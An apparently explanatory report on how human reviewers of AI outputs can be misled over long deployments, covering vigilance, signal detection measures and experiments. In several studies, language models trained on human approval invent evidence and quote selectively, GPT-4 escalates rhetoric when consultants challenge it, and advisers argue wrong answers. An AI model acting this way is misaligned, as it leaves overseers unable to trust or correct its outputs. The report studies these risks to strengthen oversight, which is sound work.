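# Keeping human reviewers of AI outputs resistant to persuasion over long deployments

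## What reviewers of AI outputs do and how their judgement can weaken

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Developers rely on it when they train models, and companies rely on it when they give AI agents access to real code and accounts. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. A reviewer is a person who judges an AI system's output or proposed action and can reject it.

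Many reviewers check AI outputs for months, over thousands of items, nearly all of which are sound. Meanwhile the AI systems change, and newer ones tend to be better at explaining and defending what they produce. It is difficult to tell whether a reviewer is as hard to fool in the sixth month as in the first week, because reviewers can start missing flaws for several unrelated reasons, most of which don't involve persuasion.

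### The reviewing jobs

Raters supply the judgements that developers use to train language models. Typically a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer. Ordinary users do something similar, less formally, when they score a conversation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some of them, users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, yet those users rated the conversations favourably. Because ratings may be used in further training, a mistaken one can also affect the model's later answers.

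Code reviewers decide whether to add an AI's change to a program. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues of experienced developers who oversaw coding agents, including one developer who was working in an unfamiliar programming language. These developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct once it passed its unit tests (small automated checks of single pieces of a program). Both shortcuts save a lot of time and probably work in most cases, but a test checks only what its author thought to check.

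Approvers decide whether an agent may take actions that affect the outside world. For example, a coding agent that is about to delete a folder stops and prompts the user to allow or refuse. The user wants the task finished and is also the main safeguard against its going wrong. Users who see these prompts repeatedly stop looking closely at what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

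Auditors check a system's work after the fact, or in bulk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a hospital where an AI tool reads head scans for bleeding, marks suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist uses the tool and can override it for the patient at hand. A senior radiologist then audits the recorded diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the tool's performance. The first radiologist can stop an error before it does harm, while those who review results over days or weeks can have the whole system retrained. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians more generally as shifting from decision-makers to reviewers of AI output.

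### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Jobs like this had problems before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over the control work and people stayed on to watch. Bainbridge observed that a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the rest, which includes noticing when the automation fails.

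People are bad at watching for rare events. Citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She added that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Plants had tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A mandatory comment box might fail to keep approvers attentive for the same reason.

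Bainbridge thought the more serious irony concerns competence. The plant has a control system because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator has to check that it is working. A person cannot verify in real time the decisions of a computer that works faster and weighs more variables, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) find the same situation in AI-based medical diagnostics, but also cite cases where human operators caught the errors of automated systems. "Impossible" is too strong as a general verdict. It fits best where the reviewer has no independent way to check the output, and a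 code reviewer who can run the program is better placed.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge AI outputs. Bainbridge's plant operators had mostly done the job by hand before the computers came, and she worried that the next generation would never acquire the skills that automated plants still relied on. She thought classroom teaching without practice would not fill the gap, because people neither understand such knowledge well nor remember it. She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift, or a simulator where that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and claim that long use of AI wears down the abilities needed to review it. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is self-reported or preliminary, so the claim is plausible but not settled for people who review AI for a living.

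Bainbridge's operator might be bored or out of practice, but the valve controllers in his plant gave him no reasons for their settings. A language model, by contrast, delivers its output with an explanation, usually a fluent one, and can answer objections. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as signs that an answer was accurate.

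### Persuasion and the things that resemble it

Here, a reviewer is persuaded when the AI's argument for a flawed output leads them to accept it. We can detect this by showing the same flawed output to some reviewers with the argument and to others without it, then comparing how often each group accepts it. We call the difference the persuasion gap, which is not a standard term. If 40% accept the output with the argument and 20% accept it without, the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap near zero means that the argument does not make reviewers more likely to accept the flawed output. The gap can be negative if the argument reveals the flaw.

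Over a long deployment, the gap might widen because reviewers have become easier to persuade or because a new version of the model produces more persuasive arguments. These causes need different remedies. Showing a fixed set of old outputs and arguments to both veteran and new reviewers would help to distinguish them.

The other causes of missed flaws can operate even when the reviewer sees no argument. Fatigue is tiredness from work, which builds over hours and mostly clears with rest. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection over a single work session, and it can appear within Bainbridge's half hour even in someone who arrived fresh. Both largely reset between sessions, so neither alone explains why a reviewer does worse in June than in January, unless the shifts have got longer.

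Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, such as an approval prompt or a warning. It depends more on the number of repetitions than on the hours worked, and it can carry over from one day to the next. Despite its name, "approval fatigue" probably comes mostly from habituation to hundreds of similar prompts rather than from tiredness.

People searching for targets miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. For reviewers of AI outputs, what matters is therefore the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are flawed or dangerous. Laboratory searchers show the effect within a session, but because it depends on rarity, it could persist in a deployment for as long as flaws stay rare.

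Automation complacency means reduced checking of an automated system because it is usually right. It develops after the system has built a track record, which may take one long session or several months. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Experts showed it as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. These conditions fairly closely match those of a developer who approves an agent's actions in one window while writing something else in another. The finding should carry less weight for full-time raters, who have no second task.

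AHRQ conflates the vigilance decrement with complacency, using the first term for the way clinicians may grow less watchful over time around an AI that rarely errs. It is better to separate the two, because a break may restore attention that has declined over the past hour, but there is no reason to expect it to undo trust built over six months of good answers.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when it is wrong, is closely related to complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping products of how people allocate attention. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the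 Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Some reviewers check less for good reason. Recalibration is a justified change in scrutiny after evidence that the system has become more or less reliable, and it can happen as fast as the evidence comes in. To an observer, a reviewer who checks less because of such evidence may look exactly like a complacent one, who checks less without evidence to justify it.

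The effects of training against any of these problems can fade over weeks or months. Trainers use short repeats of the earlier training, called boosters, to slow this.

### Measuring what has changed

Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations from a falling catch rate, so they use signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception and deals with people who must decide, on uncertain evidence, whether something is present. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring an AI as a signal detection task.

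The model is simple. Every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is flawed. Flawed outputs give more on average, but the two distributions overlap, so some sound outputs look worse than some flawed ones. The reviewer sets a cut-off and rejects whatever exceeds it. As *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on the theory for students of vigilance, sets out, this yields four outcomes: hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. For a reviewer of AI, the hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Two numbers follow from them:

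d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse normal function, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells flawed items from sound ones, regardless of how readily the reviewer rejects items. In the usual version of the theory, which assumes two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before rejecting an item. It is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks, and a higher value means fewer rejections.

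In a hypothetical example, three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each check 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are flawed. At the start, each catches 80% of the flawed outputs (the hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones (the false alarm rate). Six months later, each catches only 60% of the flawed outputs.

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c | Flaws missed (of 20) | Sound outputs rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
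| All three at the start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 4 | 98 |
| Ana, six months later | 0.60 | 0.03 | 2.13 | 0.81 | 8 | 29 |
| Ben, six months later | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 8 | 98 |
| Carla, six months later, with the AI's argument | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 8 | 98 |
| Carla, six months later, without the argument | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 4 | 98 |

Ana can tell good from bad as well as she ever could. Her d′ has not moved, apart from rounding in the rates, but she now wants much stronger evidence before she rejects anything. Ben has lost sensitivity. He rejects as many sound outputs as before and gets fewer flaws for it, as one would expect if his skills had rusted or the flaws had become subtler. (His c has risen too, which is slightly misleading. He rejects sound outputs at the same rate, so his cut-off has not moved relative to them. The flawed outputs now look more like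 sound ones, and that shifts the midpoint from which c is measured.)

If every output reaches Carla with an explanation attached, her ordinary record is identical to Ben's. Only comparing her judgements with and without the AI's argument shows that she can still tell sound outputs from flawed ones as well as before, and that she has a persuasion gap of 20 points. Persuasion would not always resemble Ben's decline. If the AI's arguments also persuaded her to accept sound outputs that she used to reject, her false alarm rate would drop and her record would look like Ana's. Persuasion needs a separate test because no pattern in d′ and c is unique to it.

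Complacency does not correspond neatly to either d′ or c, because it can change both without changing how well the reviewer judges the outputs they read. Suppose a reviewer approves one output in four without reading it and checks the rest as carefully as ever. The hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the false alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.075, so d′ becomes about 1.69 and c about 0.59.

Plain accuracy is misleading for this purpose. Ana got about 90% of her decisions right at the start and about 96% after six months, while the number of flaws she let through doubled. A reviewer who approves everything scores 98%. The formulas don't work for that reviewer, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers handle this with a correction such as Hautus's log-linear one, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the totals of flawed and sound outputs. The perception study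 *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* applied this correction to false alarm rates of zero. With 20 flawed and 980 sound outputs, it gives a reviewer who approves everything a d′ of about 1.3, which is an artefact of the unequal totals.

Chance can also make a reviewer appear to decline. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 flaws in one period and 12 of 20 in the next, the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so a reviewer who had not changed could easily produce it. For the same drop in the catch rate to reach twice its standard error, each period would need about 40 flawed items, or 2,000 outputs at this base rate.

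### When fewer rejections are the right response

It is tempting to read Ana's record as a failure. Whether it is one depends on how rare flaws are and what mistakes cost. The criterion is adjustable, and people can move it in line with the payoffs for hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its summary of the theory. The best place for it follows from comparing expected costs. A reviewer should reject when the chance that the output is flawed, times the cost of missing a flaw, exceeds the chance that it is sound, times the cost of a false alarm. With Bayes' rule, this becomes a threshold on the strength of the evidence:

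threshold = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. The evidence is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the reviewer's observations would be if the output were flawed than if it were sound.

At p = 0.02 the first factor is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should reject an output only when the signs of a flaw are at least 49 times as likely in a flawed output as in a sound one. For a reviewer with the starting d′ of 2.12, the correct policy would then catch about 4 of the 20 flaws, miss the other 16 and reject about 2 sound outputs. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1, and the reviewer should reject whenever the evidence favours a flaw at all.

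The same arithmetic can be run in reverse to find how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify Ana's behaviour. At the start she acted as though a miss were about 31 times as bad, and six months later about 9 times as bad. If she reviews wording changes on a help page, even 9 may be too high. But 31 looks too low if she approves changes to a payment system, where a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss could cost a fortune.

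A reviewer should also reject less when the AI really improves. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a fall in the base rate of flaws from 2% to 0.5% raises the threshold for rejecting an output from 49 to 199. But reviewers learn the base rate mostly from the flaws they find, and a missed flaw looks just like a sound output, at least until something breaks. Ben found 16 flaws in his first thousand outputs and 12 in his last thousand, so to him the AI seems to have improved by a quarter. If he becomes less strict as a result, he will find even fewer flaws, and the AI will seem to have improved further.

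Planting known flaws among the real items, a method called seeding, measures what share of them reviewers catch, because the number planted is known. Bainbridge noted that people often proposed to cure lapses of vigilance by artificially raising the rate of events. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which flaws were planted should reduce that problem, but seeding also makes flaws more common, and reviewers catch common flaws more easily than rare ones. For example, adding 40 outputs with planted flaws to 2,000 outputs, 40 of which are already flawed, raises the share of flawed outputs from 2% to 3.9%. The hit rate measured with seeding may therefore be higher than the same reviewer's hit rate without it.

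## Experiments in which AI systems persuade the people checking them

Training a model on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters approve of, so the model can gain approval by being right more often or by getting better at seeming right. Researchers have tested on paid evaluators whether models get better at seeming right. Others have recorded consultants' arguments with a model about its advice, or compared AI systems with expert human persuaders. Nearly all of these experiments measured people within a single session.

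### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' judgements. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and scores the outputs in the raters' place. The language models had about seven billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

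In the question-answering task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw which answer the model chose and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a Python program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. After a practice round, they dropped people who did badly, especially those who agreed blindly with the model, so the remaining evaluators were probably better than average.

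For question answering, the team trained one model on a reward that imitated human judgements of arguments in this task, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests available.

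| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column shows what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. This report calls these errors misses, because evaluators accepted wrong outputs, and uses "false alarm" for rejecting a sound one. With the task-specific reward, the hit rate fell from 59% to 35%. The evaluators' overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

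The question-answering result comes close to measuring a persuasion gap. The researchers calculated wrong approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. Reviewers approved these answers about 24 percentage points more often after training. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted the passage selectively and stuck to one line of reasoning, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Those contradictions may have alerted reviewers to the error, so the gap compared with no argument at all could be smaller than 24 points.

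The programs, by contrast, came with no argument. After training, the model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which evaluators found hard to read, so they relied on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. This isn't persuasion in the sense used here, and withholding the AI's explanations wouldn't help.

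Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain either result. They used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

The team also ran a comparison in which the model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. When people judged 160 of the original 250 questions again, correctness had gone up, approval had risen slightly or even fallen, and wrong approvals had increased much less than under the other rewards. In question answering, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for improving them, and evaluators tended to mark themselves unsure. This suggests that the misleading arguments came from rewarding approval rather than from further training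 itself. A developer who went by approval alone would have preferred the misleading models to the more accurate ones.

Later work has cast doubt on how ordinary the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and attributed a significant part of the findings to major bugs. They estimated that the code cut passages so short during training that more than 85% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was given no passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The critics then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the human evaluation. The original team replied that they had left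 out the passages deliberately, to imitate hurried human judges, who can't check long documents either.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it does much less to weaken the evidence that people can be misled. Screened, paid evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved far more wrong answers once a model had learned to sound plausible, and it hardly matters here whether the model learned this through a bug. The critics also found less wrong with the programming experiment, and doubted that its flaws explained most of the effect.

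*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on other tasks. After training, more than 80% of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating. On a benchmark of political neutrality, weasel words became about 10% more common, empty rhetoric 6%, and unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) about 4% each. These figures fit the same concern, but they describe the model's wording and don't measure how many errors a reviewer would have let through.

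### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The evaluators in these experiments could not question the model, but reviewers at work often can, and asking an AI to justify its output is an obvious way to check it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kellogg, Randazzo, Lifshitz and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

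Walsh counts 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, whereas Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants. The larger figure seems to cover everyone in the wider experiment who worked with the AI, and the smaller one only those who tried to check its answers. If so, about 70% never tried to check them, which may be the more worrying result.

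The consultants who pushed back checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or simply disagreed. According to a summary by Skills4Good AI, they made 132 such attempts, and each time the model argued harder instead of reconsidering. It first added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised transparency but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it combined appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to rapport with the user. For example, it called its errors minor, showed its calculations at length, or described the analysis as something "we" were doing. The researchers named this behaviour "persuasion bombing".

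The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied but much weaker evidence of how its replies affected people. The researchers did not randomly assign some consultants to a model that answered challenges neutrally, so we can't tell how many would have accepted the same advice without the rhetoric. Consultants who challenged the model may also have differed from those who didn't, or may have received worse answers initially. A model should defend a correct answer against a mistaken objection, so escalation is a fault only when the original answer was wrong.

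The e-learning researcher Stephen Downes doubts that the business case had a correct answer. He also objects that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023, and newer models may well respond differently. Even so, the consultants' method of checking looks unsafe, because they asked the model to confirm its own claims and it could produce supporting material faster than anyone could verify it. Trials of redesigned review tasks could test whether it helps to tell users which tactics a model is using.

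### AI systems against expert persuaders

As recently as 2025, the pooled evidence suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is a poor guide to how persuasive the latest models are.

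The best evidence on recent models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

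The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the topics and been paid to research them. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points, and in the fourth experiment the AI raised more than three times as much for charity as canvassers did.

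The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

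This last finding should worry anyone who relies on human review. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, a participant who spent the whole time checking them would have had about 23 seconds for each. An agent that attaches a long justification to every proposed change puts its reviewer in much the same position.

Still, changing someone's political attitude is different from getting a reviewer to approve a wrong answer. A policy view usually can't be right or wrong in the way a program can, and the participants lost nothing by changing their minds. Nobody had asked them to look for errors. A shift on the scale also doesn't always change a decision, since a person who moves from 20 to 33 out of 100 is still opposed. However, 48% of those who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. A reviewer who can run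 the code or look up the source also has a defence that these participants mostly lacked.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable.

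This decay usually comes too late to help reviewers, who tend to decide within minutes of reading an argument, when its effect is strongest. If a developer accepts a faulty change to a payment system, the fault stays in the system even if the developer later becomes sceptical. The decay does suggest that one persuasive conversation has little lasting effect on people's beliefs, which makes it less likely that a few good arguments early in a deployment would make a reviewer more lenient for months. But reviewers of AI get a new argument with every item, and the follow-up did not test the effect of repeated arguments.

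### Persuasion towards wrong answers

A quiz comes closer to the reviewer's situation, because its answers are right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions on trivia, common misconceptions and future events. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person paid for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question.

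When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when humans argued for it. When Claude argued for the right answer, they chose it 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for human persuaders. People who saw Claude's misleading arguments were also less accurate than people who took the quiz alone.

These averages can be expressed in signal detection terms by treating each quiz taker as a reviewer who accepts or rejects the persuader's answer. With Claude as the persuader, d′ is about 1.3 and c about 0.55. With a human persuader, d′ is about 1.4 and c about 0.33. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that Claude was more persuasive than people mostly because it made quiz takers more willing to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were only slightly worse at telling Claude's right answers from its wrong ones than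 at doing the same with a human persuader. A reviewer affected in this way would have a record like Ana's in the earlier example, which a manager might mistake for increased efficiency.

### When research makes reviewers surer of a wrong answer

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people judge systems more capable than themselves. In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than unaided people or the model alone, which gave grounds for optimism. Participants credited their success to strategies such as cross-examining the model.

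Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suspected a simpler explanation, that participants deferred to the model only when they didn't know the answer themselves. Consistent with this, participants who answered factual knowledge questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who had exchanged none did best.

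Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of about 70. The model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the pair scores 85, which is higher than either scores alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's arguments. On those 60 questions, the person catches none of the model's errors. As models take on harder work, reviewers can answer a smaller share of the questions independently, so the pair's advantage over the model alone shrinks.

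The transcripts don't prove that people deferred. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. In the other task, which used long stories that participants had no time to read in full, Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy. They claim only that deferring may account for some of the gain, which seems right.

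Their own main experiment is harder to explain away. They recruited 106 freelancers to each judge 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. The freelancers knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

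The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did about as well as if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

Researching GPT-4's answers also made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. When they found nothing against an answer, many took that as support for it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits existing beliefs.

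A search that finds nothing wrong with an answer justifies some increase in confidence. Say a model is right 75% of the time, and a search exposes 30% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing wrong, confidence should rise from 75% to 81%. For the wrong answers that the search exposes, it should drop to zero, so average confidence in all wrong answers should fall to about 57%. In the experiment, it rose. Either participants overrated what their searches could reveal, or the sources they found were misleading on these questions. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so the second explanation can't be dismissed. Searching still helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

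In this experiment, no one designed GPT-4's arguments to deceive. The participants correctly believed that the model was usually right, and this belief appears to have been enough to bias how they read the evidence. Experts in law or surgery might well have done better.

### From one session to months of review

Reviewers can be persuaded within a single session, even without boredom or long familiarity with the system. People who were fresh and paid for accuracy still approved wrong answers. The persuasion gap is therefore probably above zero when a deployment starts, and an organisation can't assume that its reviewers will need protection only later.

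The experiments can't show which way the gap moves after that. Errors were also much more common in them than in most real review. About half of the outputs that Wen and colleagues showed their evaluators were wrong, as were half of the answers that persuaders argued for in the quiz and a quarter of GPT-4's answers in the confirmation bias experiment. People who encounter that many errors have good reason to doubt the next argument. The same argument may work better on reviewers who expect outputs to be fine because only 2% are flawed, but none of these experiments varied the error rate to test this.

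Recchia and colleagues ran their main experiment over several weeks, which makes it the closest of these experiments to a long deployment. They compared confidence before and after research on each question, but did not compare the first week with the last. Because each participant saw the questions in random order and the data are public, someone could easily check whether participants became more likely to agree with the AI over time.

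Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer, but they measured how much of a conversation's effect lasts, not the effect of hundreds of conversations. They name repeated conversations as a priority for future work because the effects might persist or build up. Repetition could also make people more sceptical. Even within the ten-question quiz, Claude became less persuasive as people learned it was unreliable.

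## Experiments on whether repeated contact teaches people to distrust a misleading AI

People should start to doubt an AI after it makes several errors, but only if they find out about the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which each participant dealt with the same adviser five times, and compared participants who found out about the errors with those who didn't.

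Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Each question had two options, one of them correct. The questions were hard, and 90 students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

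The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a mixed adviser in two, and an unhelpful adviser in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the helpful adviser's answer, 80% to the mixed adviser's and 61% to the unhelpful adviser's. Feedback therefore helped, but less than we might hope. The students felt very unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, most students who had just seen an adviser fail four times in a row still followed it, though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out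 of 7.

These students also couldn't tell why the adviser had failed. Someone had instructed it to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes. A reviewer who takes deliberate deception for a mistake may keep asking the model to explain itself.

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students got no feedback, and the adviser's track record no longer had an effect. The helpful adviser persuaded 90% of students on the fifth question, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%. The students still rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often than the other two, but this didn't change whose advice they took. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser who disputes it is unreliable.

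### Talking people out of answers they were sure of

The first two experiments ran at different times, so their students may have differed. In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder by choosing a fifth question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to that question, so "helpful" describes only the first four conversations.

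Roughly half of the students had no conversations and instead saw a one-line hint each time, which stated the AI's answer without reasons. Comparing them with the students who had conversations comes very close to measuring the persuasion gap.

| Adviser's record | Feedback | Accepted the wrong answer after a conversation | Accepted it after a bare hint | Persuasion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Yes | 67% | 25% | 42 points |
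| Unhelpful | Yes | 21% | 6% | 15 points |
| Helpful | No | 38% | 19% | 19 points |
| Unhelpful | No | 48% | 16% | 32 points |

Without feedback, an unhelpful adviser that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half of the students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. It succeeded more often than the helpful adviser, though chance could explain that difference. With feedback, the unhelpful adviser's success rate fell to 21%.

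The gap is positive in every row and averages 27 points, so the argument accounted for much of the effect. The differences between rows are less certain. In their main test, Jones and colleagues found no reliable sign that the track record mattered more for conversations than for hints.

Feedback also left students more exposed when a previously accurate adviser misled them. Those who had learned four times that the adviser was right followed its wrong advice 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those whose adviser was just as good but who got no feedback. With about 50 students in each group, this difference is roughly three times its standard error. The extra trust was recalibration rather than complacency, because it was a reasonable response to the evidence.

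### Human advisers and the starting level of trust

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online and gave all of them feedback. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and either could have a helpful or mixed record. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI.

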